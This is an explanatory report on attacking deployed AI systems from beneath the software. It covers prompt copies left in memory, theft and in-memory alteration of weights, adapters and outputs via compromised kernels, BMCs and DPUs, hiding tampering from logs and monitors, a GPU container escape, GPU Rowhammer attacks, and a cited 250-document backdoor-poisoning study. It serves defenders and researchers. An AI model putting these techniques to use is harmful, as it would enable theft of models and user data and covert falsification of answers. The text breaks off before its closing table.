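# Attacks on AI systems through the operating system and hardware, and the defences against them

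## The layers beneath an AI system and who can reach them

An AI model in use consists of files and running programs on a computer. The most valuable file holds the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and the model's design can run the model. The programs depend on an operating system, which in turn depends on chips and the software built into them. A person who controls any of these lower parts can copy the weights, read users' questions or change the answers without touching the AI software. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) call such attempts system attacks, as opposed to algorithmic attacks, which work only through a model's inputs and outputs, whatever machine the model runs on.

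The European standards body ETSI described how hardware affects AI security in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); The role of hardware in security of AI* (2022). The usual way to check that data is intact is to compute a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), sign it, and compare it with a new hash later. But the machine that may be compromised also computes the hash. ETSI argued that compromised hardware therefore undermines the check and also lets an attacker leak AI data selectively. Vendors can patch most software fairly easily, but fixes for hardware are often partial, and some affected machines are difficult to reach.

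### The path of a question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a medical test result. The question is encrypted in the browser and stays encrypted until it reaches the server's network card. The card then uses direct memory access (DMA) to write the still-encrypted data into main memory without going through the processor. Someone reading the memory at this point would see only scrambled data. The serving software, or a separate machine in front of it, then decrypts the message. From then until the answer leaves, an ordinary server handles the question as plain text.

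The software unpacks the request, places the question in a template with the developer's instructions, and splits the result into tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Each step makes copies. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) counted them by putting a random marker in each prompt and searching the program's memory after the answer was complete. They found 13 or 14 readable copies per prompt. After twelve users had sent questions one after another to the same running program, its memory still held text from eleven of them, about 10.8 megabytes in all. The text remained because programs normally release memory without erasing it, so the old contents stay until new data overwrites them. Clearing selected buffers reduced the recovered text to about 3.35 megabytes, but the same eleven users remained exposed. The tests used llama.cpp, a popular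 program for running models on personal computers, so the counts may not hold for the software in large data centres.

The tokens then cross the internal bus, usually PCIe, to the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the arithmetic. The weights took the same route earlier. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how the server copies them from main memory to GPU memory when the service starts, and how they stay there unencrypted for as long as it runs. The bus traffic is normally unencrypted too. Serving software also places the weights in large unbroken blocks for speed, and this regular layout lets a thief work out from a raw copy where one part of the model ends and the next begins.

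The GPU works in two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass and fills its working memory, the key-value cache, with intermediate results for every token. It then produces the answer one token at a time, reading the weights and the growing cache at each step. The cache also sits unencrypted in GPU memory, and it is sensitive because it derives from the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier attacks that reconstruct information from it. The threat model of *SpliTEE* (2026), a proposal for private inference, accordingly assumes that the company running the server can see everything an ordinary GPU receives or computes.

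The finished tokens return over the bus to main memory, where the software turns them into text, encrypts it and leaves it for the network card to collect and send. Moving part of the computation to a GPU does not clear the question from main memory. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this and still found nine marked copies there after one request, and the same nine after ten idle seconds. After the program stopped, they found none in its memory, but they did not establish whether the chips themselves still held the data. Some of the desktop applications around the model also kept conversations on disk in plain text.

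### Layers and privilege

ETSI's specification *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) divides an AI server into hardware, basic software and an "application enabling" layer. These layers need to be divided further to explain the attacks.

The top layer is the application, here the chatbot service. It calls libraries, such as PyTorch for the model's mathematics and NVIDIA's cuDNN for the GPU. Libraries run with the application's permissions, so a flaw in one exposes whatever the application holds.

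The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs beneath all other programs and controls their access to memory and devices. It keeps a page table for each program, which translates the addresses the program uses into physical locations in memory. A program cannot reach a location that its table leaves out, which keeps programs out of each other's memory. However, the kernel writes the tables, so it can give itself or anyone else access to any program's memory. Most drivers, the software that operates particular devices, run inside the kernel with the same powers.

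The page tables that restrict programs do not apply to a network card or GPU that uses DMA. A hardware unit called the IOMMU limits which parts of main memory such a device may reach. It can stop a rogue device but not a rogue kernel, because the kernel (or the hypervisor below it) sets the limits.

Cloud companies usually add a hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one computer, each with its own kernel. The hypervisor allocates physical memory to the virtual machines and can normally read all of it. The AI company Cohere tells its customers in *Security Model* that, without special protection, the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory."

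Firmware is software stored in a device or on the mainboard that runs before or beneath the operating system. The mainboard's firmware starts the machine and loads the next piece of software, so it can alter the kernel before the kernel runs. GPUs, network cards and drives also have their own firmware.

Servers also contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely. It is more beside the other layers than under them. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, says BMCs operate separately from the operating system and firmware, even when the server is shut down. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls BMC firmware "highly privileged" and warns that intruders can use it to control a server while bypassing the usual security tools.

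At the bottom are the processors and memory chips, which carry out and store everything above.

The order of the layers matters because each one can normally read and change what runs above it but not what runs below. An application can encrypt its files and network traffic, but it has to decrypt the data to compute with it, and then both the data and the key are in memory that the kernel and hypervisor can read. Trusted execution environments prevent this by having the processor isolate regions even from the kernel and hypervisor. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic aims to use them to make user data readable only inside servers that can prove they are trustworthy. Some attacks let a program interfere with the layers below it. In Rowhammer, for instance, a program flips bits in memory it has no permission to access by accessing neighbouring rows very rapidly.

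### Phones and embedded devices

Phones, cameras and cars have the same kinds of layers in a different arrangement. One chip usually combines the processor, the GPU and often a neural processing unit (NPU) for AI, and these parts share one memory. These devices rarely have a management controller or run workloads for more than one customer.

The main difference between a server and a phone is who holds the device, since a server is kept in a guarded building while a phone is in the hands of its owner or a thief. Banerjee and colleagues rank physical access as the strongest position an attacker can have and note that it is common where models run on devices outside the developer's control. An attacker with physical access can read memory chips shortly after power-off (a cold-boot attack), copy the whole memory, or connect to the ports that engineers use for debugging. If a company ships its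 model's weights inside an app, any customer could therefore attack the model. Customers are also at risk themselves, because a thief may go after the photographs and messages that the model has processed.

Embedded devices also have exposed sensors. In a driver-assistance system, for example, the camera's picture passes through wiring, firmware and drivers before it reaches the model, and someone who controls any one of these can replace the picture.

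The owner depends on the manufacturer for repairs. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), a literature review commissioned by Google, found published weaknesses in GPUs and NPUs, including leaks through side channels (timing, power use and other by-products of a computation) and flaws in the makers' proprietary software that malicious programs can exploit. The reviewers warned that closed, built-in AI functions leave customers reliant on the vendor's security practices and less able to respond to an incident. ETSI wrote its 2026 specification for data centres and edge computing sites, and leaves makers of phones and embedded devices to adapt it to their own constraints.

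### Falsification and theft

An attacker who controls a lower layer can falsify data or computation, which is a breach of integrity, or steal secrets, which is a breach of confidentiality. ETSI (2023) uses these categories to sort the threats to each asset of an AI computing platform, and also includes loss of availability (deletion, destruction, overload). The table adapts this classification to four assets.

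| Asset | Falsification | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A tampered driver replaces a camera picture before the model receives it | An administrator reads a user's question in main memory |
| Training data | An intruder edits stored examples so that the trained model contains a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger | Someone recovers the data set from a drive that its owner did not wipe properly |
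| Weights | An attacker changes numbers in memory, and a medical model gives wrong results | An attacker copies the weights from GPU memory and runs the model elsewhere |
| Outputs | Malicious software swaps the answer after the model has computed it | Malicious software records the answer before the server encrypts it |

According to ETSI, an attacker with complete control over the platform can change inputs and outputs arbitrarily. ETSI's 2023 report excludes countermeasures against complete control or physical destruction from its scope.

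An operator who notices that a model's weights have been falsified can restore a clean copy, but stolen weights cannot be taken back, and the theft may not disturb the service at all. Falsification usually requires more precision than theft, because the attacker must know what to change to make the model fail in a chosen way, whereas copying the model requires only read access.

### Five attacker positions

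Which of these harms an attacker can cause depends on the layer that the attacker can reach. Five positions cover most cases.

The attacker with the least access is an unprivileged program on a shared machine, such as another customer's virtual machine or another app on the same phone. Page tables and the hypervisor are meant to keep it away from other people's data, so it needs a flaw in one of the layers below, or a side channel. *PAGE404* (2026) measured the delays that arise when a system moves blocks of memory to or from a GPU. Because a language model's running time grows with the number of tokens, these delays were enough to estimate the length of another user's prompt and answer. Length reveals far less than content, and the conditions favoured the attacker. The demonstration used 20 prompts on a small model (Google's Gemma 3 1B), the attacker had to know which model was running,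 and the researchers had altered how the victim programs requested memory.

An administrator of the host controls the kernel, the drivers and usually the hypervisor. The administrator may be a dishonest employee of the cloud company or an outsider who has gained the same access. Either can read the memory directly, without relying on indirect measurements. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier attack, TunnelS, in which modified drivers copied GPU memory while the PCIe bus was idle and the model continued to answer.

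Reinstalling the operating system removes an intruder from the kernel but not from the firmware. This is a good reason to treat control of the two separately, although Banerjee and colleagues put them in the same class. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is an especially useful foothold for an attacker. The trade outlet Industrial Cyber reports in *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* that hackers can use it to disable Secure Boot, which checks that only approved software starts, and to manipulate data on attached drives. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that NVIDIA's own security researchers, testing BMC firmware used in data centres, found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits.

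A person with brief physical access, such as a technician or a thief, may have only minutes with the machine, but that is enough to remove a drive, plug into a debugging port or fit a device that records traffic on the bus. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment called Hermes, which reconstructed a neural network without loss from recorded PCIe traffic alone. ETSI's 2026 specification requires manufacturers to disable external debugging ports before a platform goes into service.

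Attacks from the supplier's position happen before the victim switches anything on, and they have the clearest record of real incidents. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, report that in late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package named torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch's test releases, and the standard installer gave priority to the public index, so developers received the malicious package, which sent user names, system settings and files from their home directories to the attacker. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in a file format that can run code when a user loads the file.

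Both incidents involved software, and the malicious code started with no more rights than the person who installed it. A chip supplier could instead start at the bottom layer. ETSI describes hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a circuit that consist of a trigger and a payload. The circuit behaves normally until a rare condition sets off the trigger, so the change is very hard to find by testing. The evidence ETSI cites for these Trojans comes from research, including demonstrations that they can enter through chip design software.

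## Changing a model's answers from the operating system, driver or firmware

An attacker who gains control of the kernel, a driver or the firmware of a working server can falsify a model's answers by changing what it computes while it serves users. This does not require tampering with the supply chain. The security company Eclypsium examined this possibility in its October 2026 report, *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the host machine, with its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers, as the easiest target.

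Operators often check a model's files before loading them, but an attacker can change the model in memory afterwards. Eclypsium, quoted in International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026), calls the difference between the checked files and the running state that produces the answers an "integrity gap".

### What an attacker can alter in a running model

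The weights are the most direct target. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. If an altered weight raises the score of "yes" by 2 and leaves the score of "no" unchanged, it multiplies the odds of "yes" over "no" by e², or about 7.4. A model that gave "yes" a 10 percent chance against "no" would now give it about 45 percent, and would still write fluently.

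It is hard to find a change that has this effect and few others, because most weights influence many answers. An attacker who has a copy of the model can search for a suitable change and test it in advance. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report on data centre security, warns that hackers can use stolen models to create vulnerabilities and bias outputs. If the victim runs an openly published model, the attacker can download it. It is easier to damage the model's answers indiscriminately. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Toronto cut a model's accuracy from 80 to 0.1 percent by flipping one bit in GPU memory. However, users would soon notice a model that fails so badly.

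Developers often customise a model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the original ones. In a common design called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the software uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many. An attacker could replace the adapter with one trained for another purpose and leave the main weights intact. Some servers keep a separate adapter for each customer, so the attacker could change the answers one customer receives without affecting the others.

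The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, is the simplest part to alter because it is ordinary text. An attacker who knows nothing about the weights could add one sentence to make a shopping assistant favour a particular brand. However, users can sometimes persuade a model to repeat its instructions, which would reveal the addition. Many services process the system prompt once and reuse that part of the key-value cache in later conversations. An attacker who altered the stored cache would affect every conversation that used it, without changing the text of the prompt.

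An attacker who controls the operating system can also replace a numerical library with a modified copy, because the operating system determines which copy a program loads. The modified library could calculate correctly unless the data contained a rare pattern chosen by the attacker. An operator who compared the weights in memory with the originals would find no difference. A modified GPU driver could have the same effect, since the driver passes work to the GPU and returns the results.

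An attacker with kernel privileges can change a finished answer without understanding the model, for example by replacing a dose, a name or a link before the server encrypts the text. This works best for short passages. To reverse the argument of a long answer, the attacker would have to write a convincing substitute, perhaps with a second model. Chat services also tend to send an answer piece by piece, so the attacker often has to act before the model has finished.

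Changes made only in memory disappear when the service reloads the model from a clean file, but an intruder who still controls the kernel or firmware can repeat them after every reload. A restart can also help the attacker by erasing the evidence from memory before an investigator can examine it.

Attackers can sometimes change a model's answers with much less access than control of the kernel or firmware. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw software that let researchers reach Ollama, a program for running models locally. They used DNS rebinding, which tricks a browser into letting a malicious website communicate with programs on a private network. They then made lasting changes to the model's behaviour through Ollama. NVIDIA has patched the flaw.

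The damage can also spread beyond the conversation, because many programmers use models to write code. In a report quoted by Geller, Eclypsium warns that a subtle change could bias a model toward "weakening certificate validation" or choosing unsafe dependencies. Certificate validation is how a program confirms that it has reached the genuine server, and dependencies are outside code that the program relies on. If a programmer accepted such a suggestion, the weakness would remain in the finished product after the operator had repaired the AI server.

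### Silent changes to training data and logs

An attacker who controls the kernel also controls access to stored files, because programs normally read and write them through the kernel. The attacker can edit training examples on the drive and reset the recorded modification time so that the files appear untouched. A less visible method is to leave the drive unchanged and have the kernel return an altered file to the training program but the original to an administrator, so that an inspection on that machine would find nothing wrong.

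A model trained on altered examples retains what it learned from them on every machine that runs it, including machines the attacker never reached. Reinstalling the compromised server therefore does not repair the model. The operator may have to find the altered examples and train again, which is far more expensive than restoring a clean copy of the weights.

The number of altered examples can be small. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents were enough to give models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters a simple backdoor, which made them produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers added the documents directly to the training data without compromising a kernel, but an intruder with write access to the data could make the same change. More complicated backdoors may need more examples.

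Logs are vulnerable for the same reason. A compromised kernel can drop an entry that records the intrusion or change it before it reaches the drive. Conversation logs may mislead investigators even if nobody edits them, because an attacker can change an answer after the service has logged it. The log then contains the correct answer even though the user received a false one.

Monitoring tools on the same machine face a similar problem. Many of them use eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the Linux kernel. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that attackers can deceive these tools by compromising the eBPF program that supplies their data. Immediately copying logs to another machine protects the entries already sent, but a compromised kernel can still send false ones.

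### The Eclypsium demonstration

Eclypsium tested changes to a running model on an NVIDIA computing platform, as CNN first reported (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). In one case, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights and significantly raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a tampered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care (何, 2026, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*).

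A doctor would recognise the altered medical advice as dangerous, but a forecast about Taiwan has no correct value to check it against, so an analyst might take a moderately higher number for an ordinary difference of judgement. Governments already use AI in intelligence work. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) mentions a mistaken AI-assisted US intelligence report from the spring of 2026 that could have led the US Navy to stop a Chinese ship. The paper presents the case as an error and does not suggest tampering.

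According to Kalaycı, the attack works only if protective settings are off and the attacker already has access to the server's BMC or its data processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a network card with its own processor and operating system, which cloud companies use to handle the server's network traffic and storage. From the DPU, an attacker could read and change code and data in the server's memory.

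The DPU would make such changes by direct memory access, so security software on the server, which mostly watches programs and files, may miss them. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes this kind of compromise as outside the view of traditional security controls.

According to 何, Eclypsium said that the attack would take less than a minute and that users would notice nothing. That estimate probably excludes the time needed to gain control of the BMC or DPU, which the attack requires. An attacker would also have to choose and prepare the change to the model.

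An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory access protections effectively block this path. The usual protection is the IOMMU. Such protections were off in the demonstration, so the reply does not contradict it. Eclypsium itself said that the controls work only as well as operators configure and use them. The practical danger depends on how many AI servers run without these protections and whether an intruder can disable them. On many servers, administrators can change the mainboard's firmware settings through the BMC, so an attacker who controls the BMC may be able to turn off the IOMMU at the next restart.

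Both companies had commercial reasons to publicise the subject. Eclypsium sells a product that checks GPUs, servers and BMCs for tampering, and says on its website that leading AI cloud providers use it. NVIDIA, which took part in the demonstration, announced a new security platform against hardware attacks and misbehaving AI agents. However, two independent hardware security experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. Eclypsium also briefed the NSA and CISA. The demonstration used NVIDIA hardware, but Eclypsium says the method could also work on other makers' hardware.

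The demonstration shows that someone with this access can steer a model's answers on real hardware. Because it was a planned test, it is not evidence that criminals or governments have done the same to a working service.

### Reaching the management controller

However, attackers have exploited flaws that could give them the necessary access. The clearest example is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that AMI supplies to several server makers. Eclypsium discovered it and published its findings in March 2025. The flaw, rated 10 out of 10 for severity, lets someone who can reach the BMC's management interface bypass the login and act as an administrator.

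In June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, the first BMC flaw listed there. CISA includes a flaw only when it has reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack. It did not identify the attackers or victims, and the listing does not show that anyone used the flaw to change an AI model.

An attacker who controls a server's BMC can reach the model by attaching a virtual drive, starting the server from an operating system on that drive and altering the kernel on the internal drive. After another restart, the altered kernel loads the model and can change any part of it. Secure Boot and drive encryption make this harder, and the restarts interrupt the service, which may alert the operator. The attacker can also use the BMC to install altered firmware, which takes longer to prepare than an altered kernel but is harder to remove.

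NVIDIA warns that one compromised BMC can also give an intruder hidden and lasting access to a whole fleet of machines. Data centres often connect their BMCs to a common management network and use the same firmware on many servers, so a method that works on one may work on the rest. The nine working exploits that NVIDIA's researchers built for BMC firmware were laboratory results. Operators can reduce the risk by keeping the management network off the internet and separate from the network that customers use, but an intruder who already controls a server may be able to attack its BMC from inside the machine.

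### Escaping from a GPU container

Customers of a shared AI service can sometimes reach the kernel without going through the BMC. Many services run each customer's software in a container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. Containers share the host's kernel, which lets them start faster and use fewer resources than virtual machines. But because the kernel is shared, a customer who escapes from a container may gain control of the kernel that the other customers also use.

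The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects a container to the GPU and its driver when the container starts. Part of the toolkit runs on the host with full administrator rights. In July 2025 the security company Wiz described a flaw in that part, CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz named NVIDIAScape. The toolkit accepted certain settings from the container it was preparing, and a malicious container could use them to make the toolkit run the attacker's code on the host with administrator rights.

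From there the attacker could read or alter the models and data of every customer on the same machine. Wiz estimated that 37 percent of cloud environments contained a vulnerable version, but many of these would have been hard to attack because outsiders could not run their own containers there. The services most at risk were those that let customers run their own containers on shared GPUs. NVIDIA released a patch in July 2025.

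Wiz demonstrated NVIDIAScape in a test and reported no attacks that used it. In 2024 the company had found a similar escape in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, and NVIDIA's first patch for that flaw was incomplete. Wiz advised cloud companies not to rely on containers as the only barrier between customers. If each customer's containers run inside a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes a container reaches only that virtual machine's kernel and needs a second flaw to reach the host.

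In a demonstration called GPUThor, researchers also gained administrator rights on the host by flipping bits in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

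## Flipping bits in GPU memory: Rowhammer

To use GPUThor, an attacker only needs permission to run a program on the GPU, which anyone who rents one has. The attack doesn't require a flaw in the container toolkit or a hijacked management controller. The program uses Rowhammer to change bits in memory that it has no permission to write to. Researchers have studied Rowhammer in computers' main memory for more than a decade, but nobody had shown it on a separate graphics card until 2025. By August 2026 researchers had published at least five such attacks, and the later ones took over the whole machine.

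### Why memory cells flip

Main memory and GPU memory both consist of DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory must regularly read every cell and restore its charge, a process called refresh. All the cards that researchers have successfully attacked use GDDR6, a type of graphics memory whose standard allows 32 milliseconds to refresh every row once. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) measured about 23 milliseconds for this on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, which some cloud companies rent out.

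To read a single byte, the chip has to open the whole row containing it, which on the A6000 holds two kilobytes. Each opening slightly speeds up charge leakage in neighbouring rows. This is harmless in normal use because the next refresh restores the charge. But if a program opens the same row many thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that the chip reads a 1 as a 0. Some cells represent 0 with a full charge, and these flip from 0 to 1. The next refresh then preserves the error, because it restores whatever value the chip reads.

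On the A6000, Lin and colleagues needed at least 12,300 row openings to flip a bit. In main memory, the number fell from about 139,000 for DDR3 to about 10,000 for the later DDR4, because manufacturers packed smaller cells closer together. The A6000 takes roughly 45 nanoseconds to open a row, so about 500,000 openings fit between two refreshes of the same row, some 40 times the minimum needed.

Memory manufacturers responded with target row refresh, in which a circuit in the memory chip tracks the rows that programs open most often and refreshes their neighbours early. However, the circuit can track only a limited number of rows, which Lin and colleagues estimated at 16 per bank on the A6000 (a bank is a block of rows that works independently of the others). An attacker can therefore open many decoy rows as well, so that the circuit refreshes the decoys' neighbours while the real target continues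 to lose charge. Opening the decoys leaves the attacker much less time to open the rows next to the target before its next regular refresh, which is one reason why the first attacks on GPUs produced so few flips.

GPUs were also harder to attack than ordinary processors because their memory takes about four times as long to respond to a request, and NVIDIA does not publish how addresses correspond to rows. The researchers worked out the mapping by timing memory accesses, and made up for the slow responses by sending many requests in parallel, which GPUs are designed to do.

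### GPUHammer: eight flips and five ruined models

GPUHammer demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. The paper tested four memory banks on each of three GPUs, for about 30 hours per bank. It found eight bit flips on the A6000 and none on a laptop RTX 3080 or an A100, a server GPU with a different type of memory, HBM (high-bandwidth memory).

They then used the flips against a victim's model. In their scenario, the attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, with error-correcting code (ECC) off. The attacker first found a weak cell in its own program's memory, then released that memory so that the victim's model would load there. This worked because the victim used a common memory manager that immediately reuses memory that other programs release. The attacker could not choose which weight would land on the weak cell, so the researchers tried 50 placements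 for each model, which took about half an hour.

The researchers tried four of the flips on five well-known image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips could hit the top bit of a weight's exponent, the part that sets the scale of the number, and make the weight enormously larger. A single such flip reduced the share of test images the models identified correctly from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two flips changed less important bits and had almost no effect. None of the eight flips could hit the corresponding bit in a model with 32-bit weights, although the researchers thought a longer search would probably find one that could.

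GPUHammer could therefore ruin a model's accuracy but not control its outputs, and the attacker had to share a GPU with the victim. The researchers suggested that the GPU's page tables might be a better target.

### From one flipped bit to the whole machine

A GPU keeps page tables in its own memory, and each entry contains a physical address. If Rowhammer flips a bit in that address, the entry points somewhere else. With some preparation, the attacker can make it point to another of the attacker's page tables. The attacker's program can then edit that table like ordinary data and give itself access to any location in GPU memory. Each entry also has a field that determines whether the address refers to GPU memory or main memory. The attacker can change this field to try to reach main memory too, including the kernel.

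The driver normally keeps page tables away from users' data, which should prevent this. But it places them predictably, and in 2026 three research teams found ways to make the driver put new page tables next to memory the teams controlled.

Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, also improved the hammering by opening the rows on both sides of the target, which reduced the number of openings needed from about 13,000 to 8,500. They tested 25 cards and found flips on 16 of 17 A6000s, so the card in the GPUHammer study was not unusual. The number of flips ranged from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte. They found none on the other eight cards, which were from NVIDIA's next generation, Ada.

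Only about 9 percent of the flips were in positions the researchers could use to attack a page table. At the average rate of 4.65 flips per hour, an attacker would need a little over two hours to find a usable one. The attack then took an average of 63 seconds, over 100 trials, to gain read and write access to all GPU and main memory. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the victim program revealed the location of its secret, which a real attacker would have to search for.

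Another team developed GeForge, which also manipulates page tables. According to Positive Technologies' *Rowhammer vs. Nvidia GPUs*, it produced up to 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and gave the attacker full administrator (root) access to the host.

GDDRHammer and GeForge can reach main memory only if the IOMMU is off. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes this as the default in motherboard firmware. Turning it on would keep these two attacks out of the kernel, but it would not protect other users' data in GPU memory, because the GPU accesses its own memory without going through the IOMMU.

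### GPUBreach: root access with the IOMMU on

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, also attacked page tables on an A6000 with ECC off. They found 34 bit flips in six memory banks. Nine were usable, or about one for every three hours of searching. The attack itself then took less than 20 seconds to gain access to all GPU memory.

They used this access to alter cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that performs much of the matrix arithmetic in AI software. Its code contained 5,436 branch instructions, which determine the step a program runs next. The researchers looked for one whose removal would ruin a model's answers without crashing the program. They changed branches at random for 24 hours without success, but a systematic search found one in less than two hours. Removing it cut the accuracy of five image models from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent and changed their running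 time by less than 7 percent.

Checking the models' weights would not reveal the change, and users cannot normally inspect the library's code once it is in GPU memory. The attack shows on real hardware that an attacker can make a model give wrong answers by changing a library instead of the model. The damage was as crude as in GPUHammer, and the researchers did not make a model give a particular wrong answer. However, write access to all of GPU memory would also allow more precise changes.

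The same access let them steal data. They copied the memory of language models with about 7 billion parameters, roughly 16 gigabytes each, in about a minute and a half. They used simple statistics of the weights to identify which of four openly published model families each copy belonged to, but did not rebuild a working model. They also targeted private encryption keys that stayed in GPU memory for less than a millisecond, and recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

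GPUBreach's most important result was root access to the host with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU worked as designed, limiting the GPU to the part of main memory reserved for it. But the IOMMU has to leave that part open because the GPU and its driver exchange messages there. The driver, which runs in the kernel, used some values from these messages, such as their length, without checking them. When the researchers made the hijacked GPU write false values, the driver wrote past the end of its own buffer and changed other kernel data. The researchers used this to gain root access.

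Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver trusted the GPU in this way. The attack assumes the attacker has already learned certain kernel addresses through a side channel, and it leaves the GPU unusable until someone resets it. They also tried the driver part of the attack on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card. It worked on both, but they had to simulate the bit flips because neither card produced any.

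GPUBreach shows that memory access protections do not protect a driver that trusts a hijacked GPU. It does not contradict NVIDIA's reply to Eclypsium, because it does not show that these protections fail against a hijacked management controller or network card.

### Error correction and GPUThor

All the attacks so far required ECC to be off. In July 2025, after GPUHammer, NVIDIA urged customers to switch it on (The Hacker News, 2025).

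NVIDIA has not published how its ECC works. From their experiments, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, inferred that the card stores one extra byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. It calculates the check bits when it writes the block. When it reads the block, it calculates them again and compares the two sets. What happens next depends on how many of the block's 128 data bits have flipped:

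- After one flip, the mismatch between the two sets identifies the bit that changed, and the card flips it back.
- After two flips, the mismatch does not correspond to any single bit. The card reports an error that it cannot repair.
- After three flips, the mismatch can look exactly like that of a single flip somewhere else in the block. The card then "repairs" a healthy bit, so that four bits are wrong, and reports a successful correction.

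ECC stopped the earlier attacks because two of their flips almost never fell in the same block. A bank on the A6000 has about 8.4 million blocks of 16 bytes. If n flips fall at random among B blocks, the expected number of pairs that share a block is about n²/2B. GPUHammer found about two flips per bank, so the chance of both falling in one block was roughly 1 in 8 million. The number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so an attack that produces a thousand times as many flips produces about a million times as many pairs.

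GPUThor produced several thousand times as many bit flips. Earlier attacks on GPUs had opened the decoy rows about as often as the rows beside the target. GPUThor uses a larger share of the openings on the rows beside the target, while still diverting the built-in defence to the decoys. With ECC off, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, compared with about 550,000 for the best attacks on main memory. Taking over the A6000 with GPUHammer's method took almost 22 hours, most of it spent searching for a usable flip. With GPUThor, it took about a minute.

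The A6000 averaged 14,311 flips per bank. At that rate, the formula predicts about 12 blocks with two flips, and the researchers found about 13. Across the four cards, they counted 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16-byte blocks. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

The researchers made these counts with ECC off, so they show the errors ECC would have had to handle. They could test ECC directly only on the A6000, which they owned, because the cloud company that rented them the other three cards did not let them switch it on. Their attack on the A6000 with ECC on caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one triple flip that it repaired incorrectly.

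The card registered the triple flip as a successful correction, so the attacker's program kept running with a corrupted page table. The same steps as in GPUBreach then gave the attacker root access, with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

The card detects double flips and stops every program, but this takes about 10 milliseconds, during which programs can still use the corrupted data. Lin and colleagues found that 26 of the 94 double flips were in usable positions, and they gained root access before the card stopped their program. The attack worked only with the IOMMU off, because the GPUBreach route around it, through the driver, is hard to complete in that time.

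ECC made the attack much slower to prepare. The researchers needed about four days to find suitable cells without setting off the card's alarms. The final stage then took less than two minutes. They also assumed that no other customer was using the GPU.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack gives root access on all four cards with ECC on. The paper supports that claim only for the A6000. The A5000 would probably be easier to attack, since it had far more double and triple bit flips, but nobody has shown a takeover of that card with ECC on.

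An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service needs much less. On the A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until it was reset. The researchers estimated from published repair times for cloud servers that this would keep a machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. The card also permanently replaces each damaged row with a spare. After 18 hours of hammering, one bank had run out of spares and the card met NVIDIA's conditions for a warranty replacement, so a dishonest owner could use the attack to get a new card.

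The table compares the five attacks. Its flip counts, which Lin and colleagues collected in the GPUThor paper, are for the A6000 with ECC off.

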